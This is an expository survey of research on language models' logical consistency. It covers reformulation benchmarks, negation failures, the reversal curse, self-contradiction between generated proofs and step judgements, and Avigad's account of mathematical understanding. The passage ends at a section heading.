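| De Morgan's laws | On any day, the baker does not open the shop or she lights the lamp. … | Yes |
| Double negation | … Is it not the case that she did not light the lamp? | Yes |
| Answer-reversing negation | … Did she leave the lamp unlit? | No |
| Passive voice | … Was the lamp lit by her? | Yes |

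Quantifier rewriting replaces "every" with "no … not". De Morgan's laws turn "not both P and Q" into "not P or not Q", so applying them to the quantifier version gives an "or" statement.

The answer-reversing question is meant to detect a model that answers "yes" to everything, because its answers would be perfectly consistent across all the other forms. The passive is a control that changes the grammar without adding a negation, so a model that handles the passive but fails on contraposition probably has trouble with the logic rather than with rewording in general.

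### High accuracy, lower consistency

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) describes CRTBench, a benchmark of 1,750 questions in 350 families, each with a base question and four reformulations. In April 2026, Gu and Chen asked several models to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Base accuracy is the share of base questions a model gets right. Family consistency is the share of families in which it gets all five questions right.

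Even a model with no special weakness would score lower on the second measure, because it must answer all five forms correctly. If all five forms were as easy as the base question and errors were independent, a model with 98.9% base accuracy would get about 94.6% of families entirely right (0.989⁵). The last column gives this figure for each model.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Base accuracy to the fifth power |
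|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

Five of the seven rows are higher than the calculated figure. Errors tend to cluster because a model that misreads a premise will probably get several forms of the question wrong, and clustered errors affect fewer families than the same number of scattered errors.

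GPT-5.4-mini falls 34 points short, which is more than errors could explain if the forms were equally easy. With five forms and an error rate of 1.1% on each, at most 5.5% of families could contain an error, even if every error fell in a different family. Some forms must therefore be much harder for the model than the base question. The scores by form show which ones, counting a pair only if the model gets both the base question and the reformulation right.

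| Form | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | 72.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Double negation | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Quantifier rewriting | 90.0% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Answer-reversing negation | 94.6% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 92.3% | 99.1% |
| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
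| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families. Judging by the percentages, it failed the contrapositive pair in 80 families and the double-negation pair in 54, but the passive pair in only about four. More reasoning effort removed most of these failures, but telling the model to think step by step raised its family consistency only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

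### When "cannot be determined" counts as wrong

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 50% to 94% on nested negations and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on quantifier questions. These changes cancelled out, leaving the overall score at 86.6%. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and the answer key counted all 119 as wrong. These were its only errors on those questions. Without reasoning, it had given that answer five times.

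Some of the 119 may not have been mistakes, depending on how the questions were worded, but Gu and Chen print no question from this category. One common type of quantifier question would justify the answer. Suppose everyone who ordered rye bread today paid in cash. Did anyone who ordered rye bread pay in cash? In Aristotle's logic, the answer is yes. In modern first-order logic, the premise is also true if nobody ordered rye bread, so it leaves the question open. Longer reasoning is more likely to cover that case.

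This could excuse only some of the answers. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions but to 38 of the 50 double negations, so in at least 14 families it gave a definite answer to the base question but not to its double negation. If the two versions are equivalent, one of those answers is wrong whatever the premises were. Without the quantifier category, GPT-5.4 at high effort would have had 97.7% family consistency, so the conclusion about whether reasoning helps the model depends on 50 families that readers cannot yet inspect.

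### Mislabelled questions

Some of the sample questions that Gu and Chen print have doubtful labels. One base question asks whether it is true that cats are mammals. It contains no conditional, so it has no contrapositive, but its family includes a "contrapositive" that asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. Another family asks whether an animal that is a mammal is necessarily a dog. Its "negation flip" asks whether we can rule out that the animal is a dog, but the right answer to both questions is no, so the flip doesn't reverse the answer. The "passive" version in that family says that being a dog is "sufficient for" being a mammal, which changes the vocabulary but doesn't use the passive voice.

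GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contraposition is therefore an imperfect measurement. The cat question belongs to the nested-negation category, which has 50 families. Even if the model had failed the so-called contrapositive in all 50, it would still have failed 30 more in other categories, so the weakness is probably real but may be smaller than it looks.

Family consistency measures both whether a model's answers agree with each other and whether they are correct. A model that answered all five forms as if rain leaves the ground dry would be consistent in the ordinary sense but would fail the family. Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand, but they did not measure whether independent annotators agreed on the labels. They also did not test people on the questions, so their remark that stacked negations affect language models much more than people rests on comparing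 different experiments.

### How people do with conditionals

Contraposing a premise can change which inference a question requires. One CRTBench family gives the premises that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Modus ponens gives the answer in one step. If the rule is contraposed to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the solver needs modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". The solver must also recognise that "not not wet" means "wet".

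People find this harder too. In psychological experiments, nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, but typically only 60% to 75% accept modus tollens. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in the 1990s that people accept it less often when the "if" part is negative, as it is in the contraposed rule about rain.

Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, is harder still. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and participants must choose the cards that could show whether the rule is false. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, and about one in ten gets it right. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that nearly three quarters of their participants succeeded when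 the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

People who fail to turn over the 7 in the Wason selection task still understand "if", so when a model misses a contrapositive, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand the word. GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% falls within the human range for modus tollens, but this means little because people in those experiments mostly answered different questions, often about letters and shapes. A fair comparison would require people to answer the CRTBench questions.

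### Agreement without an answer key

A tester can also measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, separately from whether they are correct. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering that checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the correct output. In the paper's example, a model reads that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, and judges whether Tweety can fly. It then gets the same question with the first premise changed to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". If the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong.

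Zhou and colleagues wrote each question in logical notation, applied an equivalence law or another change meant to preserve the answer, and translated the result back into English. Over 3,091 pairs, the six models' rates of conflicting answers ranged from 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner). The results for GPT-5.2 divide as follows.

| Answers to the two versions | Share of pairs |
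|---|---|
| Both right | 56.8% |
| Different, with the original right | 16.5% |
| Different, with the original wrong | 10.3% |
| The same wrong answer twice | 16.4% |

An agreement test cannot detect the pairs in the last row because it has no answer key. GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly, but it got more than a fifth of those wrong when they were put in a logically equivalent form. A benchmark that scores only the original questions would not show these failures.

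Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the conflicts to check that the pairs were equivalent. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 as possibly faulty, and people who reviewed those found that five were faulty, about 1.4% of the sample. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the conflicts that GPT-5.4 didn't flag.

Changing the premises as a group produced conflicts in 16% of pairs, while changing the names or symbols in the question produced them in 33%. In one case, a model judged a conclusion about text-summarising software to be true, but switched to "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words. The model failed to reason from form alone, but it did not treat one proposition in two ways, because a sentence about meaningless symbols is not about software. Conflicts of this kind therefore don't help determine whether a model grasps a particular proposition.

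### Compounding errors and faulty paraphrases

A model's consistency can be much lower than its accuracy simply because each set of related questions gives it several chances to make a mistake. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* gives results for 18 models on 493 sets of logically related questions. The best, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of sets. The sets contain just under four questions on average, so if errors were independent, the model would get every answer right in about 49% of sets (0.83 raised to the average set size). If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, independent errors would explain nearly the whole gap.

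In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked models whether mathematical theorems were true, first in a standard wording and then in several others. To reduce the effect of differences in mathematical knowledge, they kept only the 43 theorems that every model had accepted in the standard wording. At least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer for 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's answer for 41.9%.

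A model might also change its answer if it were asked the same question again. To test for this, Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times with random sampling, and counted a change as systematic only if the model was right on at most a quarter of its attempts at the reworded theorem. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 37.5% when they counted every change, so the wording rather than chance caused nearly all of its failures.

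Thomas and Thomas also checked the paraphrases, which GPT-4o had written. Of the 15 that changed a connective such as "if", seven were wrong. Typically, GPT-4o had turned a one-way "if" into "if and only if", so a model that correctly answered "false" was marked wrong. They found such errors by flagging any paraphrase that most models rejected after accepting the original. When they applied the method to an older benchmark, MathCheck, they found four faulty paraphrases in 129 groups. Removing those four dropped GPT-4o from second to fourth place among four models, because it had been agreeing with the faulty versions. The method would also flag a sound paraphrase that most models misunderstand, so a person still has to read whatever it flags.

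### Questions with "not" in them

Negation is hard for models, but this is difficult to test in English because negated questions can be ambiguous. Take the question "Is it not true that the lamp is on?" Someone who sees that the lamp is on should answer "no" if the question is literal, but the natural answer is "yes" if it is an invitation to agree.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured the effect on questions about words such as "probably" and "might". They asked 29 models whether it was "incorrect" or "invalid" to draw some conclusion, and then whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, far below chance. It answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions, as one would expect if it took them as invitations to agree. Some failures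 on CRTBench's double negations, which begin with "Is it NOT the case that", may also come from a different reading of the question, although the capital letters favour the literal one.

Hasan and colleagues' main claim is that only nine of the 29 models beat chance. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and reported the lower figure. This exposes a model that always gives the same answer. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of valid inferences but rejected only 3% of invalid ones. Most of the models that could reason before answering had reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

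The result is less convincing for the stronger models because of the answer key. One premise says that Savir might be at a party, which leaves open whether he probably will be. But when asked whether it is *false* that he probably will be, a model must answer "yes" to match the key. Gemma 4 31B scored 37% on negated questions about invalid inferences, which pulled its lower score down to 67.5%. On questions without negation, it accepted 97.7% of valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of invalid ones. The bias in the weakest models remains without the negated questions, since only ten of the 29 then beat chance.

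Open questions avoid the ambiguity of "yes" and "no". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" The models repeated between 37% and 71% of their originally correct answers, so a model might answer "Madrid" to both questions. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The oddness of the second question, which a person might take for a misprint, doesn't by itself explain why models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Someone who rules out Madrid because it is the capital should find the second question easier the more certain they are of that fact.

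Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the models to find the cause. The word "not" weakened the components that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", and strengthened a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". When the original answer had strong enough support, this weakening was not enough to suppress it. Earlier psychological research suggests that people instead recall the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude. A model that replies "Paris" is right, but it apparently did not reach that answer by reasoning from the fact that Madrid is the capital.

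### Adding something irrelevant

If a model understands why a conclusion follows, adding an irrelevant passage should make no difference. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this on 38 models with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each asked with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The passages, typically about 37 words long, lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points across the models, and 37 of the 38 did worse with them. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others.

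The written solutions gave little sign of the problem. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, a model judged that the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 86% of solutions without the passage and 85% of those with it. But the share whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 58% to 46% with the passage. The models had evidently used the irrelevant passage to build a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

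This tests something slightly different from equivalence, because the longer problem contains more information than the shorter one. It also depends on the passages being irrelevant. Most readers can't judge that for themselves, because Akimitsu, the preprint's sole author, shares the problems only with researchers who ask, to keep them out of training data.

### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the best-known failure of this general kind, the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could identify what she had directed, but could not name her when asked who had directed it. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often failed to name her son.

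Many people took the reversal curse as proof that language models do not grasp even simple facts, but later work points to a narrower problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which the failures came from word order in the training data, not from misunderstanding inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. Some reversals are also invalid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "rye is a bread" does not imply that a bread is rye.

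The problem persists under ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B scored near 0% on reversed facts. When they trained it to fill in hidden words, it reached 45% on facts about fictional celebrities. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Both experiments used small models, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the largest current ones.

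Even after successful training, a model may not have a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and found the two far apart, with no simple, consistent step from one to the other. The models seemed to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, although the analysis could have missed a more complicated link.

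The reversal curse concerns recall of facts learned in training. Models use information much more flexibly when it is in the prompt, as the premises are in CRTBench. A tester who asks about facts from training therefore cannot tell a failure of logic from a failure of recall unless she also asks the question with the fact in the prompt.

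## Comparing a system's reasoning with its judgements elsewhere

Equivalence tests use questions the tester wrote, but a tester can also use the system's own work. She takes a step from a derivation the system produced, shows the system that step on its own, and asks whether it is valid. If the system rejects a step it used, it has made an error in one place or the other, and as with other agreement tests, she can tell this without an answer key. Language models often contradict themselves in this way. It is less clear whether they lack a stable grasp of the content or grasp it but apply it unreliably.

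### Faulty steps shown on their own

In one ProofGrid proof, GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and then concluded A15. This is like learning that Ann bought bread or cake and concluding that she bought cake. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked GPT-5.2 separately whether A15 follows, it said no and pointed out that A16 could be true and A15 false. It answered correctly every time they asked.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made a similar mistake when it inferred A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10. It may have confused the conditional with the one listed just before it, "if not A4 then not A10", which together with A10 does imply A4. But it also treated "A6" and "not A7" as contradictory, which is harder to explain as a misread premise.

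Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated the test with nine leading models, each of which had written proofs for 300 combinatorial puzzles. They took one logically faulty step from each proof that contained any and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave suitable counterexamples. Every model also rated the steps as easy to judge, with an average difficulty below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

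Arkoudas and Batzoglou do not describe a comparison with valid steps, and a model that called every inference invalid would also have rejected all 928. Indiscriminate rejection is an unlikely explanation, though, because a model doing that would not reliably find correct counterexamples, as these models did. The models might still have rejected some of their own valid steps, which would be another kind of inconsistency.

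### The Epistemic Stability Index

Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure such conflicts with an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI), which compares two sets of judgements by the same model. Here one set is the model's 300 proofs and the other is its verdicts on individual steps. A proof conflicts with the verdicts if it contains at least one step that the model rejects when it sees the step alone. If r is the share of proofs that conflict, then

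ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

The index is 1 if no proof conflicts and 0 if all do. The constant γ, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou set to 5, makes the first few conflicts lower the score more than later ones. GPT-5.2 had 58 conflicting proofs, so r = 58/300 = 0.193 and 1 + 5r = 1.97. Dividing log 1.97 by log 6 gives 0.38, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 0.62. Without the logarithms it would be 0.81.

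| Model | Conflicting proofs | Share of proofs | ESI | Lines with a logical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61 | 20% | 0.61 | 2.5% |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 | 3.6% |

A randomly chosen proof by GPT-5.2 has a 19% chance (r) of conflicting with the model's own verdicts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40% because they mistakenly treat the index as a probability, although its logarithms change the scale. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced such conflicts in more than half of their proofs.

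The index also depends on how a model's errors are spread across its proofs. GPT-5.1 made errors in a smaller share of its lines than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did, but twice as many of its proofs contained an error, so its index is much lower. An empty proof counts as stable because it contains no step to reject. This inflates the index for o3, which sometimes returned no proof.

The index falls to 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when only incorrect proofs are counted. Someone reasoning from a mistaken theory would score high on this version of the index, because they would defend the same mistakes when asked about them separately. A low score means that the model rejects many of its own errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see one practical advantage in this, since a model that can recognise its errors may be able to correct them when asked to check its work.

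### Defining a concept and using it

A tester can similarly compare a system's definition of a concept with its use of that concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

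Their argument starts from the premise that an examiner can learn a lot about a person's understanding from a few questions, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will define the form wrongly and get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions on which every misinterpretation a person might have gives at least one wrong answer. A machine might have a misinterpretation that no person would have, which gives correct answers on the whole keystone and wrong ones elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models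 only if the models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

This condition is stronger than necessary. An exam would also work for a machine with misunderstandings very unlike human ones, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer. But nobody has a list of the ways language models misunderstand concepts, so an examiner cannot check this in advance.

To see how often the problem arises, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Each model defined a concept, then classified examples as instances or non-instances, generated an instance that met certain constraints, and edited an example so that it became or stopped being an instance. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got about 28% of the classifications wrong and failed 40% of the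 generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, which is why the published figure is 0.55. The table gives ordinary percentages for four of the models. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which a model generated an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its own output was an instance.

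| Model | Wrong classification | Wrong generation | Wrong editing | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Mancoridis and colleagues take the contradictions as evidence that the models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were almost always consistent with each other but differed from the answer key about as often as the other models' answers did. DeepSeek-R1 may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or drawn their boundaries differently from the people who wrote the key. Some boundaries were debatable. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

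In another test, after answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. Claude asked how two people are related if one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. Models were asked to make some answers slightly wrong, so some of these differences may have arisen because a model failed to include an error.

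#### Whether people would do better

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that a correct definition does not guarantee understanding even in people, because students memorise definitions and standard problems for exams without understanding them. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also looked at cases in which a model had both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly, and found that it did only modestly better on further examples. But they did not give the whole test to people, so nobody knows how large the human gap between defining and using these concepts would be. The post says it would probably be smaller than the models' gap, and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

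Another criticism in the post is that doubling the error rates inflates them. This is a fair warning to anyone who reads 0.55 as a 55% error rate, but the post halves all three columns, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the rates for tasks where guessing succeeds half the time. The post's figures of 20% for generation and editing are therefore too low.

### Models as judges of their own work

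The seven models in the Potemkin benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, but the idea behind it is a little older. West and colleagues proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it, whereas people normally need that understanding to produce such work. Their experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied by task. The ProofGrid models showed the reverse, judging single steps correctly but failing to write whole proofs.

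The closest evidence for newer models comes from twelve tests of ten models by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026). In each test, the model first produces something with a required property and then judges whether it has that property. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then tries to solve it. Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The average on the "none of the above" test was 0.40.

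In another test, the model must answer a question correctly but justify the answer with a false explanation presented as true. The instructions give the example of answering "4" to 2 + 2 and explaining that two and two make five. The model is then shown its own response and must judge whether it combines a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. The average score was 0.58, equivalent to agreement in 79% of cases. GPT-4o scored 1.00, while GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance.

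GPT-5's score does not show that the model cannot recognise a bad reason. It may have missed the flaws, or it may have written sound explanations despite the instruction and then correctly reported no flaw. Someone would have to read the explanations to find out which happened.

Another reason to doubt GPT-4o's perfect score is that the consistent answer in this test is always "yes". The same is true of all the tests in which the model judges an explanation, an example or a list, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks on them. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes". That tendency might explain why GPT-4o did very well on several of their tests with examples but contradicted itself in 32% of cases in the earlier study, where the right answer was sometimes "no". However, the two studies also used different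 concepts and prompts.

The lowest average, −0.08, came from a test in which the model had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise that something was missing. The instructions give a poor example of incomplete reasoning. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the sample answer is 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that further checks are needed, such as division by 5. But any composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the reasoning is already complete. A model that followed this example and later judged its explanation complete would lose the point even though its judgement was correct.

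Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. However, the comparison covered only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

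### Missing grasp or noisy execution

One interpretation of these contradictions is that the model learned to write about a concept and to answer questions about it separately, with nothing keeping the two consistent, so no single understanding underlies both outputs. The other is that the model understands the concept but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it, like someone who writes "their" for "there" and notices the error on rereading.

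The ProofGrid results fit noisy execution fairly well. The models made logical errors in only about 1% to 4% of their lines, whereas a system with no grasp of "or" would presumably misuse it much more often. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a long proof may interfere with an inference the model makes reliably in isolation. People can set the rest of the problem aside while they make such an inference, much as a program calls a separate function for a subtask.

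Judging becomes less reliable in long proofs too. GPT-5.2 recognised all 58 of its own faulty steps when it saw them alone, but found the planted error in only 64% of 53 long proofs. This suggests that the surrounding text affects accuracy, as well as the switch from writing to judging. The comparison is imperfect because the steps were different and, in the long proofs, the model first had to find the faulty one.

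Arkoudas and Batzoglou nevertheless doubt that the errors resemble human slips. They think a competent mathematician would not make them, and a beginner who did would also get the step wrong when asked about it directly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) defends the comparison with people, arguing that knowing a rule does not guarantee applying it consistently, and that many failures cited as proof that models do not really reason have close parallels in human behaviour. Mathematicians have not written the same 300 proofs, so their rate of slips on this task is unknown.

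Noise is a less convincing explanation of the Potemkin results, because a short question about a single example contains little that could interfere. Failing to generate examples of a concept is weak evidence that a system doesn't understand it, since a person can know exactly what a somersault is and be unable to do one. Failing to classify examples correctly is stronger evidence, at least where the right answers are beyond dispute.

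Some mismatches may have neither cause. Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change a probability. People may apply it correctly to a statistical problem and still disapprove of someone who uses it to judge another person, because doing so seems to violate a norm of treating people equally. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. A system can evidently use a rule and reject its use elsewhere because it applies a different standard there.

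Repeating the task is the simplest of several ways to help distinguish a lack of understanding from noise. If GPT-5.2 wrote the same proof twenty times and inferred A15 from "A16 or A15" only once, that would look like a slip. If it made the same error at the same place in most attempts, the problem would be more systematic. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 of their cases five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result. Random variation therefore explains little of the disagreement they found, although badly worded tests could also produce stable disagreements.

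Testers could also put the same inference after ten, fifty or two hundred irrelevant lines, and sometimes ask the model to draw the conclusion and sometimes to judge it. Interference from the irrelevant lines would make both tasks harder as the text grew. If the model judged conclusions well but drew them badly at every length, the two abilities would probably be separate.

Having the model reread its whole proof without being told where the error is would also help. Someone who understood the argument but made a careless mistake should be able to find the faulty step and the later steps that depend on it. A model that removed the step but kept the conclusions drawn from it would have corrected a sentence without following the argument.

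Researchers could apply the test that replaced France with China to a concept that a model defines correctly but misapplies. If the replacement changed the model's definitions, examples and verdicts, the remaining contradictions would look more like noise. If it changed the definitions but not the verdicts, the model would probably be relying on separate representations for each.

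## Reaching the same conclusion by different derivations

People doubt that a system has a stable grasp of what it says when it contradicts itself. If it instead reaches one conclusion by several derivations, or agrees with another system that used a different one, they tend to think the systems involved have grasped the same fact. But it is hard to say when two derivations are really different, and a model that gives two may have seen both in its training data.

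### Two proofs about sums of squares

The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that so is their product, 65, which equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each the sum of two integer squares, so is their product. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) compares two proofs of this theorem.

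The first proof multiplies out the brackets and regroups the result:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c² = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The last step works because one square contributes −2abcd and the other +2abcd, which cancel. For 5 and 13, the values of a, b, c and d are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the formula gives 4² + 7². Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the calculation, but Avigad thinks it leaves the theorem mysterious. The calculation doesn't show why anyone would think of ac − bd and ad + bc.

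The second proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. Since −i is also a square root of −1 and arithmetic treats the two alike, a correct calculation stays correct if we replace i with −i throughout. This replacement turns a + bi into a − bi, which mathematicians call its conjugate. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. The norm of a Gaussian integer is the number times its conjugate:

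N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

The sums of two squares are therefore exactly the norms. The norm of αβ is α times β times their two conjugates, and regrouping these four factors gives N(α)N(β). So if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

The expressions ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of the product (a + bi)(c + di), which explains where they come from. The proof also accounts for both ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i, which has the same norm as 3 + 2i, gives 8 − i.

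A reader who has followed the argument can extend it by replacing i with a square root of −2. The norm then becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form must have the same form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1², 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who had only checked the first proof could discover this by experiment, but the proof would give her little reason to try.

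### Understanding as a set of abilities

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems that have already been proved, which would be unnecessary if proofs served only to establish that theorems are true. According to Avigad, they want understanding as well as knowledge, and understanding consists of abilities. On his account, someone who understands a proof can justify each step and can also find the proof and others like it. This is close to Hamami and Morris's requirement that a reader be able to reconstruct the proof's plan.

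The same goes for concepts. A teacher asked what she means by saying that a student understands what a group is (a kind of algebraic structure) will probably list things the student can do, such as state the definition, recognise examples and apply theorems. The list is open-ended and would be different for a professor. Avigad doesn't regard this as a defect, because ordinary talk about understanding a concept is vague in the same way.

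Avigad does not tie an ability to one way of exercising it. A mathematician may recognise that a claim about whole numbers is a special case of a theorem in algebra, and it doesn't matter how her brain does this. A theory of mathematical understanding can therefore leave open whether the abilities belong to a person, a neural network or a whole community of researchers. But Avigad means to do more than describe outward behaviour. Some abilities depend on others, and he thinks an account of these dependencies would help explain the behaviour. In this respect he places himself closer to people who explain understanding by internal representations than to those who define it by performance.

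On this account, someone who knows the two-squares theorem from the algebra and someone who knows it from the norms share some abilities but not others. Both can write 65 as a sum of two squares, but the second is better prepared to work with numbers of the form a² + 2b². Whether they understand the same thing has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which abilities count.

A tester who draws up such a list can easily build in assumptions about how people do things. Avigad writes that adding multi-digit numbers requires the ability to keep track of place value. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly with no sign of carrying, so it may not keep track of place value in the way he means.

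### When two derivations are the same proof

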